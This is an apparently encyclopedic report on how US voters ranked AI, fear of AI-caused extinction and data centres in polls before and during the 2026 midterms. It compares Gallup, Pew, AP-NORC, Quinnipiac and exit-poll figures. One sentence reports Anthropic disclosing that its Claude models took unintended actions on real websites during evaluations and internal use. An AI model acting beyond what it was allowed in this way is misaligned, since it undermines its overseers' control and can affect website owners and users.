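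These majorities also don't measure how much people care about getting the rules they say they want. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that even if the issue won't affect their own vote.

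## Whether AI ranked among the country's main problems

AI did not rank among the country's main problems in the polls taken before the 2026 midterms, but how low it ranked depended on the question. When Gallup asked adults in September 2026 to name the country's most important problem, 1% gave an answer about technology. A month later, 35% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy.

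### Nine months of Gallup's question

Gallup has no separate category for AI in its most important problem series. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology". The table's figures for January and February come from Gallup (2026), and those from March onwards come from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

| Share naming it, 2026 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
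| Government and poor leadership | 32% | 29% | 28% | 28% | 26% | 26% | 28% | 25% | 30% |
| Cost of living | 11% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 15% | 14% | 11% | 16% | 13% |
| Economy in general | 9% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 11% | 14% | 11% |
| Immigration | 10% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Unemployment and jobs | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Computers and technology | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% | 1% | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% | 1% | 1% |
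| Other non-economic | 6% | 9% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

In September, technology shared 19th place with 15 other categories, including crime, education and the environment. The few answers in the technology category may not have been about AI, since a complaint about smartphones would also fit there.

With 1,200 respondents, a published 1% represents roughly 6 to 17 people, and "less than half a percent" represents about five at most. The average over the nine months must be between 0.2% and 0.8%. It would be 0.2% if every 1% was really 0.5% and the other months were close to zero, and 0.8% if Gallup rounded every figure down as far as it could. In June, 52% of adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, or at least 60 people for each one who named technology as the country's main problem.

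August and September were the first two months in a row at 1%. This could be the start of a rise, but because the table rounds to whole percentages, an increase from 0.4% to 0.6%, or two or three respondents, would look the same.

A new worry can show up quickly in answers to Gallup's question. The share of Americans naming war in the Middle East rose from less than half a percent in February to 5% in March and 8% in April. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* notes that the February interviews took place before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. No AI development between January and September had a comparable effect on the answers.

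### Where answers about AI could be hiding

Gallup sorts the answers into nearly 50 named categories, and answers about AI could end up under several besides technology and unemployment. A complaint that a few AI companies will own everything could count as the gap between rich and poor, and one about data centres raising electricity bills could count as the cost of living. Unusual answers go under "other". (Coarser coding would hide even more, and Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) uses only 12 broad categories for its 107 countries.)

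Counting every answer under technology, unemployment and "other" as an answer about AI gives a generous total of 7% for September (1% + 1% + 5%). AI would then have tied for fifth place with war in the Middle East, behind government, the cost of living, the economy and immigration. The same sum gives 5% in May, June and July and peaks at 11% in February, which would have tied AI with the economy for third place. Rounding could add about a point to each total, but Gallup accepts several answers from one person, so the sum may count some people twice.

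The true figure is surely much lower, because this count includes every answer about losing work and every unusual answer, whether or not it concerned AI. There is also no sign that fears about AI are increasing mentions of unemployment. Gallup put the unemployment category at 1% in October 2025, 2% in November and 3% in December, and it stayed within that range through September 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of adults telling Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose by six points.

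Concern about AI is harder to rule out in the largest category, government. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) points out that it isn't clear what Americans mean when they name government. Some of the 30% who named it in September may have meant that Congress is failing to control AI. But in July, 38% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans named government, a gap that suggests many of them were thinking about who is in power.

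Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked 1,793 adults an open-ended question about what candidates should discuss. The question is a useful check because Pew did create a category for AI. "Tech/AI" got 2%, which tied it for eighth place with crime and social issues, one point ahead of education and the environment. Among people who named any issue, the share was about 3%. Only 1% named jobs, so counting all of those answers as fears about AI would make little difference.

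Although 2% is low, it may mean that AI has become more prominent as a political topic. When Pew asked registered voters a very similar question by telephone in June 2018, none of the about 30 categories of answers it published was about technology.

### When pollsters supply the issues

Gallup asked its usual question in April 2026. A week or two later, Pew Research Center asked 5,103 adults to rate the size of 13 national problems. Each person rated about half of them. The table matches Gallup's categories with the closest items in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 192 Politics April Survey* (2026).

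| Problem, April 2026 | Gallup: named as most important | Pew: "a very big problem" |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare (Pew: its affordability) | 3% | 73% |
| Cost of living (Pew: inflation) | 11% | 66% |
| Federal budget deficit | 2% | 64% |
| Drugs (Pew: drug addiction) | <0.5% | 55% |
| Guns (Pew: gun violence) | <0.5% | 49% |
| Crime (Pew: violent crime) | 2% | 47% |
| Environment (Pew: climate change) | 1% | 39% |
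| Immigration (Pew: illegal immigration) | 11% | 38% |
| Unemployment | 2% | 36% |

About half of adults thought drug addiction and gun violence were very big problems, but hardly anyone named drugs or guns as the most important problem. Immigration also ranked near the top of Gallup's list but near the bottom of Pew's, partly because Pew asked only about illegal immigration, while Gallup's category can also include people who object to deportations.

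Pew didn't include AI in its list of 13 problems, so its survey didn't measure how many people considered AI a very big problem. The share who called unemployment a very big problem rose from 25% in early 2025 to 36% in April 2026, after hardly changing for three years. Fear of AI may have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that people's views of the economy worsened. The share of adults telling Gallup that economic conditions were poor rose from 33% in February 2025 to 47% in April 2026.

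On 8–12 October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults about their vote and included AI among the issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% counted the economy among the most important issues, 84% the cost of living, 69% healthcare, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so respondents chose more than three of the five issues on average. Many of the 35% therefore considered AI one important issue among several, and the poll doesn't show how many put it first.

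The gap between AI's score here and its score on open questions is not unusual. In Pew's July survey, 4% of adults wanted candidates to talk about healthcare, while 69% told AP-NORC that it was important to their vote. For AI the figures were 2% and 35%. In both cases, about 17 people considered the issue important for every one who brought it up, compared with only about three for the economy. The comparison is rough, because the two polls asked different questions three months apart and the published 2% is rounded, so it could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%. Still, it suggests that people who consider AI important are about as likely to bring it up as people who consider healthcare important, and that AI ranks lower mainly because about half as many people consider it important.

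Gallup also asked registered voters to rate issues in October. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest, and that Democrats gave most issues more importance than Republicans did. According to EconoTimes, 47% rated the situation in Iran "extremely important" to their vote for Congress, and 30% said the same of data centre construction. The 30% figure is high for a topic few voters would have recognised a few years earlier, and it is closer to Iran's score than AI's was in the AP-NORC poll. Data centres may be easier to care about than AI in general, because they affect electricity bills and particular towns.

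Even so, opposing data centres is much more common than treating them as a priority. In a September Quinnipiac poll that EconoTimes also cites, 72% of adults opposed building one in their community. If everyone who gave Gallup the top rating was an opponent, that would still leave more than half of the opponents who didn't consider the issue extremely important to their vote. (The Quinnipiac poll covered all adults, so this is only approximate.)

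Kiley and colleagues list six issues as very important to a majority of registered voters in Pew's pre-election survey. The list includes the future of democracy, at 73%, but not AI.

### Lists that make people choose

Far fewer people chose AI when they had to pick one issue. In a May Navigator Research poll of likely voters in competitive districts, 1% said AI should be Congress's top priority, the same share as for housing. The conflict with Iran got 2%, and government corruption got 15%. The Iran result suggests that a small share doesn't necessarily mean people consider an issue unimportant. In October, 64% of adults counted the conflict among their most important issues, though it may also have become more important to people after May.

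Navigator Research's May poll was the first in its series to offer AI as an option, so it can't show a trend. Earlier polls in the series suggest how much counting second choices would raise AI's share. In February, 18% picked government corruption as the top priority, and 36% picked it first or second. The figures for government spending and debt were 7% and 17%. If AI gained in the same proportion, its 1% would become 2% or 3%. It could gain more if many voters rank AI second to prices, which is quite plausible for a newer issue.

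Other pollsters didn't include AI as an option. In February, Rasmussen Reports asked 1,061 likely midterm voters to choose among eight issues, including energy policy and climate change but not AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) concludes that immigration and healthcare were the only significant issues apart from the economy, which 48% chose. The poll supports this only for the eight issues listed. A voter whose main concern was AI and jobs would probably have picked the economy.

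Pew's July list also left out AI, but respondents could write in an issue, and 8% did. About half of them wrote about government ethics, Donald Trump or Social Security. Only 3% gave answers that Pew classed as "something else", so the share who wrote in AI can't have been much higher than the 2% who named it when Pew offered no list.

Senior staff in Congress expected much the same from voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in the spring which three issues would matter most to Americans choosing a candidate. Inflation and the cost of living got 93%, and AI and data centres got 6%, with little difference between Democratic and Republican staff. The poll measured staff's beliefs rather than voters' own views, but it helps explain why a pollster with room for eight issues might leave AI out.

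The table brings these results together.

| Poll, 2026 | What people did | Result for AI | An issue that ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Named the most important problem in their own words | 1% (all technology) | Government, 30% |
| Pew, July | Named one issue for candidates to discuss in their own words | 2% (technology and AI) | Economy, 27% |
| Pew, July | Chose one issue from a list of five | Not offered | Economy, 47% |
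| Navigator, May | Chose one top priority from a list | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| Navigator, February | Chose their top two from a list | Not offered | Government corruption, 36% |
| Pew, April | Rated 13 problems, "very big" | Not offered | Money in politics, 74% |
| AP-NORC, October | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, October | Rated issues, "extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data-centre construction) | Iran, 47% |

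AI's scores vary widely, but other issues came well ahead of it whenever people could compare them.

### Important issues that aren't yet problems

In a well-known criticism of Gallup's question, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that the question mixes how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it currently is. People can care a great deal about something and not mention it because it is going well.

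Gallup's figures on the economy illustrate this. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% of adults named an economic problem and 69% said economic conditions were poor. In January 2020, 10% named an economic problem and 8% said conditions were poor. Americans probably still cared about their wages and savings in 2020, but they had much less to complain about.

How often people mention a problem also depends on what else is going wrong. In July 2020, during the pandemic, the share calling economic conditions poor had risen to 33%, but only 9% named an economic problem. Respondents could give more than one answer, but most evidently named whatever seemed most urgent.

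Gallup asks about the most important problem facing the country today, and much of what people fear from AI lies in the future. A radiographer who expects AI to take over her profession by 2040 can truthfully answer that the main problem today is the cost of living. Someone who thinks AI is the most important development of the century, but expects it to do more good than harm, can truthfully give the same answer. By this argument, the 1% figure for AI understates how much people care about it.

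Many of the harms expected from climate change, like those expected from AI, lie in the future. In April, 1% of adults named the environment as the country's most important problem, while 39% called climate change a very big problem. Gallup's 1% alone is therefore weak evidence that Americans don't care about the climate. The figures for AI were similar, at 1% and 35%, although the 35% comes from a question about voting.

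But the word "problem" can't explain most of AI's low ranking, because AI also scored low on questions that didn't use the word. Pew Research Center asked what candidates should talk about, which lets people raise a future danger, and technology and AI got only 2%. Navigator asked what Congress should make a top priority, and AI got 1%.

AI doesn't seem to have been a top answer even when people could name several problems. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to name, in their own words, up to five problems that the government should work on in 2026. The leading answers were economic issues, immigration, personal finance and healthcare. A person could have named all four and still added AI.

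Wlezien's argument is more useful for interpreting changes over time. If technology rose from 1% to 5% in Gallup's table after a wave of layoffs or a serious accident, the rise might mean only that AI had begun to cause visible trouble, not that people saw it as a more important subject. AI could also become more important to voters for several years without changing Gallup's figure, as long as prices, immigration or a war seemed more pressing.

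## Why fear of AI did not become a priority

Most voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct don't treat it as a leading political issue. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain reports that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI in their top two, so only about 2% thought it was likely and ranked AI that high.

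| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Of all respondents, 27% thought extinction likely, 6% put AI in their top two issues, and 2% did both. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be 1.6% (27% × 6%), which also rounds to 2%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true overlap could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, so there may be some link. But even at 3%, about nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely chose two other issues.

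The table also suggests that about two thirds of the voters who prioritised AI didn't think it was likely to end humanity. They probably had jobs or other harms in mind. The poll's headline exaggerates when it describes a quarter of voters as not caring, because someone who ranked AI third would count among them.

### A danger that seems far away

People may think the danger is real but leave it out of their top issues because it seems distant. This explanation works only if they expect the harm to come later or to affect other people, and if they reserve their top issues for what affects them now.

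There is good evidence for the first part. Rethink Priorities found that far fewer people thought AI was likely to cause human extinction within 10 years than within 50. In March 2026, 47% of adults told Quinnipiac University that AI affected their day-to-day lives only a little or not at all, and 21% said it affected them a lot. These answers had hardly changed in a year, even though more people were using AI.

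The second part is harder to test, but people seem to respond more to harms close to home. In Quinnipiac's polls, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their own community in March, and EconoTimes reports that 72% did in September. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives didn't rise.

Jain also notes that voters in The Argument's poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This could mean that opinion hardens once people see the effects. However, factory workers were losing jobs to machines and imports long before chatbots, so AI may not explain the answer on manufacturing. A direct test would be to ask people when they expect serious harm from AI, then check whether those who expect it soon rank the issue higher.

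### Answers people only half believe

Some of the 27% may have meant only that extinction sounded possible. If so, we would expect their answer to be only weakly related to their other views, which is consistent with the small overlap in The Argument's poll. Answers about other catastrophes also fit this explanation. Some people told YouGov in 2023 that an alien invasion was likely to wipe out humanity, but presumably very few of them planned their lives or chose how to vote with that in mind.

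The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) makes a similar argument based on people's behaviour. It notes that people read warnings about extinction and then go back to their chatbots, and that the largest protest specifically about AI safety, in London in February 2026, drew only about 300 people.

Using chatbots and not joining protests are weak evidence that someone doesn't believe AI poses a risk of extinction. Giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to reduce that risk, so even a sincere believer has little reason to stop using one. Few people march about anything, even things they firmly believe.

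The idea that people only half believe their fears also can't explain why worry about jobs hasn't made AI a priority. About seven in ten adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and many of them presumably mean it, since job loss is a much more ordinary prediction than human extinction.

### Crowded out, or counted as something else

AI may rank low because people put inflation, war and distrust of government ahead of it. If so, more people should choose AI when they can name more issues, and the polls fit this pattern. AI was chosen by 1% of voters when Navigator Research let them pick one priority, 6% when The Argument let them pick two, and 35% of people when AP-NORC let them choose several. The three polls differ in other ways, so they don't show how much of the increase came from the extra choices.

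A few urgent problems can't fully explain why AI did not become a priority, because many other issues also ranked above it. Gizmodo reports that AI came 29th of 39 issues in polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. Money worries evidently didn't stop people from paying more attention to AI, which had gained more importance than any other issue even though nearly two thirds of respondents said their lives had become less affordable over the past year.

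Blue Rose Research offers a different explanation in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), which argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system already rigged against them. The firm found that 79% worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries. If the firm is right, some people who say "the economy" are already thinking partly of AI, though probably of its effect on jobs and wages rather than the risk of extinction.

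### Parties without clear sides

Voters can't use AI to choose between two candidates who take the same position on it, or no position at all. If this kept AI from becoming a priority, voters should have trouble saying which party would handle it better. They did in March, when they trusted neither party on AI, according to *Poll: Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* (Smith, 2026), an NBC News report. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports only a small Republican lead in September.

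Politicians started to take clearer sides that month. According to SmarterArticles, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), while President Trump called fears of extinction a hoax.

The public was also dividing along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in another poll, in mid-September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

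If unclear party positions were the main obstacle, AI should become a higher priority as those positions diverge, especially for Democrats, though two months before an election leaves little time for that. Unclear positions also better explain why few people vote based on AI than why it ranks low as a problem. People can name a problem without knowing which party would fix it, as many of those who name the government itself probably do.

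### Nothing people think they can do

People may also avoid thinking about a danger because they feel helpless. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do about it.

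In the poll that Quinnipiac University published on 30 September, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet most saw a remedy, with 86% in favor of making the companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

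So people don't think nothing can be done, but they may doubt that they can do anything themselves. To find out, a pollster would have to ask respondents whether their own vote could affect how AI develops, and then check whether those who say no rank the issue lower.

Distance has the most support of the five explanations. It can explain why both extinction and job losses are low priorities, and it fits the stronger reaction to data centres. Half-belief probably explains much of the rest of extinction's low priority. The evidence on helplessness is the thinnest.

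### What people search for

People can be interested in AI and still rank it as a low priority. Search data provide a second measure of attention, because they record what people look up without a pollster's prompting.

Google Trends shows interest in a search term on a scale from 0 to 100. Google takes a sample of searches and calculates the term's share of all searches in a given place, for each day, week or month. It then sets the highest share in the chosen period to 100 and scales the others to match:

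index = 100 × (share of searches at that time ÷ highest share in the period)

Suppose "AI jobs" accounts for 4 in 10,000 searches in its busiest week and 1 in 10,000 in another. Those weeks score 100 and 25. If "ChatGPT" peaks at 400 in 10,000, that peak also scores 100 on its own chart. The difference appears only on a shared chart, where "AI jobs" would peak at 1. A term can therefore triple in popularity and still be rare. The OECD adds in *Google Trends Data* that analysts may need to remove long-term trends before studying changes over time, which matters for a subject that has grown as fast as AI.

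Americans search for AI products very often. *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States* compares the most popular AI terms with sports, celebrities and other common searches, and finds that only YouTube and American football rank higher. The comparison also included Donald Trump, Taylor Swift and the iPhone.

Searches about AI and jobs also grew in 2025, but the published figures come from companies and mostly show growth rather than how common the searches were. *Google Searches for 'AI-Proof Jobs' Skyrocket* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025) reports a surge over about a month that autumn, using data from the firm Flywheel Studio. According to FutureCIO's *Global search data reveals industries most anxious about automation*, which covers January to November 2025, worldwide searches for "will AI replace accountants" and similar questions rose 60%, and searches for AI alternatives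 to financial advisers rose 166%.

FutureCIO presents these as signs of anxiety in the professions, but someone looking for an AI alternative to a financial adviser may well be a customer hoping to save money.

Searches for data centres and AI extinction are harder to compare with searches for AI products or jobs, because there seem to be no published analyses that chart them together for 2024 to 2026. Even an apparent surge in searches about the danger may not reflect fear. In October 2026, Cawley reported in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* that searches for "super intelligence" had tripled. Trump had started using the phrase as a new name for AI, so many of the people searching were probably curious about the name rather than afraid. EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) cites the CNN analyst Harry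 Enten's finding that "artificial intelligence" was still the more common search in all 50 states.

Americans seem to pay a great deal of attention to AI, but largely as something to use. That kind of attention doesn't necessarily make it a political priority.

### Whether events moved the polls

If a single event had made the public much more afraid, polls that repeated a question word for word should show a jump in fear. Two events are recent enough to test and have poll results from before and after. One is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for it.

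The second was the wave of warnings that began when Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. One of his posts received 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). SmarterArticles reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade.

| Event | Repeated question | Before | After |
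|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | Aug 2025: 45% | Jan 2026: 49% |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | YouGov: concerned that AI could end humanity | Jun 2025: 43% | Apr 2026: 45% |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | Jun 2025: 50% | Jun 2026: 52% |
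| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 2025: 31% | 2026: 39% |
| Warnings, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Mar 2026: 55% | Sept 2026: 53% |

Only Gallup's change is clearly too large to be chance, and it can't be attributed to the statement. The two polls were about a year apart, and new AI models, layoffs and data centres during that time could also have contributed. Answers to the question on extinction, which is closest to the statement's subject, hardly changed.

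Just before the statement, the Bryson Gillette survey found that 64% of adults opposed superhuman AI, at least until it is provably safe. A year later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These results don't show whether opposition fell, because one survey covered adults and the other voters, and opposing superhuman AI "until it is provably safe" is easier to agree with than opposing it outright.

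The September warnings prompted bolder claims. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argued that the message was old but people were finally scared enough to believe it. SmarterArticles treats a POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults, taken from 13 to 15 September, as proof that fear had risen. In that poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. In a Yahoo and YouGov poll a year earlier, 53% had said this was likely.

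These are different questions. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably call it a "moderate risk" but not "somewhat likely". Without the 26% who chose "moderate", POLITICO's figure would be 37%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) links the result to the warnings, but a poll taken only afterwards can't show that they caused it. Wording also affects the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about future AI systems potentially threatening human survival. That is far above YouGov's 45% from April, but a potential threat to survival is a lower bar than the end of humanity.

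The warnings may have changed how serious people think AI's risks are without changing what they expect from it day to day. Quinnipiac's repeated question is about daily life, so the answers might not reflect a growing fear of extinction. YouGov concluded from its poll of 18–21 September that concerns were rising quickly.

A third event came too late for this kind of test. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The latest polls on the questions in the table were all taken before then, as was the late September survey on the pace of AI that Labow reports. AP-NORC asked about voting issues from 8 to 12 October, but a single poll taken around the day of the disclosure can't show a change.

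### Could concern turn into priority quickly?

Jain and The Argument's other analysts think public opinion on AI could move fast once a theoretical danger becomes real. Jain compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, was already unpopular, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling that June. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, another participant in the discussion, worries that it may take a crisis for voters to prioritize AI too.

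The comparison has some merit. In both cases a large part of the public disliked a prospect without making it their top priority, and polls about a hypothetical event can underestimate the reaction to a real one. Priorities can also change within weeks, as Gallup's figures on war in the Middle East showed in the spring of 2026.

But abortion had several advantages as a voting issue that AI lacks. The parties had taken opposite sides for decades, and both sides had campaign groups ready. The ruling came on a single day, from a court whose conservative majority voters could readily connect with Republican presidents. Voters also had a way to respond, and in Kansas they rejected an anti-abortion amendment to the state constitution less than six weeks later.

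Harm from AI might arrive very differently. If companies eliminate jobs over ten years, many people who lose their jobs won't know whether to blame AI, their employer or a weak economy, and they may disagree about which party to punish. A sudden accident clearly traceable to an AI system would be a closer match. Extinction would not be a match because no voters would be left to react, so fear of it could change an election only if people responded to a smaller disaster or a convincing warning.

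Even a sudden shock may not keep an issue at the top of the public's concerns. Four years after the ruling, hardly anyone named abortion as the country's main problem. Jain doesn't treat the comparison as a forecast, and says anyone who claims to know AI's political implications is lying.

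## Whether AI moved votes in the 2026 midterms

AI data centres became a real campaign issue in the midterms of 3 November 2026, but there is little evidence that they changed many votes for Congress, and even less that fear of AI itself did. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote, yet in October only 3% had named them as the top issue. Where data centres were on the local ballot, voters opposed them by almost three to one.

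### What it takes for an issue to move a vote

An issue can decide a voter's choice only if she has a view on it, cares about it, and sees a difference between the candidates on it. *The American Voter* (1960), a study of presidential elections by Angus Campbell and colleagues, sets out roughly these conditions. A voter who badly wants AI regulated but thinks both candidates would do equally little about it has to choose between them on other grounds.

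Saying that AI *moved* votes also means that people would otherwise have voted differently or stayed at home. A lifelong Democrat who opposes a data centre, cares about the issue, and votes for the Democrat who also opposes it meets all three conditions, but she would have voted the same way anyway.

Most Americans met the first condition, since large majorities wanted more regulation of AI. Far fewer met the second, because AI ranked near the bottom whenever pollsters made people choose between issues. Whether they met the third depends heavily on whether the issue is AI in general or data centres.

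### Preferring a candidate and choosing one

In a Quinnipiac University poll five weeks before the election, 71% of registered voters said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. In the same poll, 39% wanted Republicans to win the House of Representatives and 51% wanted Democrats to. Because 71% and 39% add up to 110%, at least 10% of voters wanted both stricter guardrails and a Republican House, which is at least a quarter of those who wanted a Republican House.

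Some of them may have had a local Republican candidate who favoured guardrails. The others had to choose between guardrails and their party, and a question about guardrails alone can't show which they would pick. For most of the 51% who already wanted a Democratic House, their preference for guardrails probably gave them one more reason to vote as they already planned to.

Asking voters whether they would switch parties over AI would be more informative. A pollster could ask Republicans whether they would vote for a Democrat who supported AI rules over a Republican who opposed them, and then ask the same question about abortion or taxes.

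Two Quinnipiac polls allow a rough check on whether the AI warnings of September 2026 changed anyone's voting plans. Quinnipiac published the first on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation set off the warnings, and the second on 29 September. The Democrats' lead in the House race went from 11 points to 12, and both parties gained a little as the share of people with no opinion fell. If the warnings moved votes towards either party, the effect was too small to show in these polls.

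### Which party voters trusted on AI

In the late September poll, 42% thought the Democratic Party would handle AI better and 29% chose the Republican Party. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll from the same month, reported by Axios, Republicans had a small edge. The gap is probably too large to be chance.

One likely reason is that many people had no settled answer. Quinnipiac asked the same question about seven issues, and the share of respondents who named neither party was by far the largest for AI.

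| Issue | Democrats | Republicans | No difference (volunteered) | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 55% | 31% | 8% | 6% |
| Cost of living | 49% | 36% | 9% | 5% |
| International conflicts | 48% | 40% | 6% | 6% |
| Economy | 48% | 42% | 6% | 4% |
| Immigration | 47% | 44% | 5% | 4% |
| Corruption in government | 45% | 33% | 16% | 6% |
| AI | 42% | 29% | 13% | 16% |

"Handling AI" is also vague. One voter may take it to mean keeping the United States ahead of China, and another may take it to mean setting strict safety rules. Small differences in the questionnaire could affect which meaning respondents have in mind.

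The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI was almost the same as their 12-point lead in the race for the House, as we would expect if many people named the party they already preferred. The Democrats led by 24 points on healthcare, which the parties have fought over for decades.

Voters who struggled to tell the parties apart on AI had some reason to. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but not on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters who wanted to stop data centres could therefore see a clear difference between the parties in Congress, but those worried about AI's dangers often had little basis for choosing.

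### What voters said on election day

The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI.

Far more voters called AI important when they could rate it separately from other issues. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that about one in four voters in the AP poll called AI data centres "crucial" to their vote. In NBC News' exit poll, 23% called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one, for a total of 56%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gives a figure of over half. American television networks have long shared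 a single exit poll, so the NBC and CBS results may come from the same interviews.

In response to the 56% figure, the libertarian magazine Reason published *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But voters also called government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) crucial or major factors in their decision. The five figures add up to 382%, so voters on average rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major.

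An experiment that Lundry describes shows how readily people can say that an issue influenced their vote. On 29 October the pollster TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters and divided them at random into two groups. It asked the first group how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of the whole second group, 33% reported an influence. The 24-point gap is several times the margin of error for two groups of this size.

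People evidently hesitate to say an issue had no effect when the question assumes it had one. If the same correction applied to NBC's exit poll, its 56% would fall to about 32%. This estimate is rough because NBC worded its question differently and surveyed people who had just voted.

| Survey, 2026 | What people did | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | Named the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
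| TrueDot, October | Named the most important issue in their vote | 3%, 14th of 15 issues |
| TrueDot, October | Said how much data centres influenced their vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, October | Said whether data centres influenced their vote, then how much | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | Rated AI data centres "crucial" | about 25% |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Rated AI and data centres "crucial" or "major" | 56% |
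| Cygnal, after the election | Said what drove their vote | 1%, last place |

OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey, and because it needs data centres, it has an interest in making them look unimportant to voters. That matters less for the experiment, since both groups answered about the same issue in the same week, and NBC's October poll also found 3%. The 1% comes from the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). He added that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

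Reason points out that 3% is still a lot for an issue that hardly anyone would have named in 2024. Most of these questions were about data centres, or about AI and data centres together, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and one afraid of superintelligence could both have called the issue crucial.

### The Bores primary and the AI super PACs

The clearest contest over AI regulation was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had written a bill to regulate AI, lost to Micah Lasher in June.

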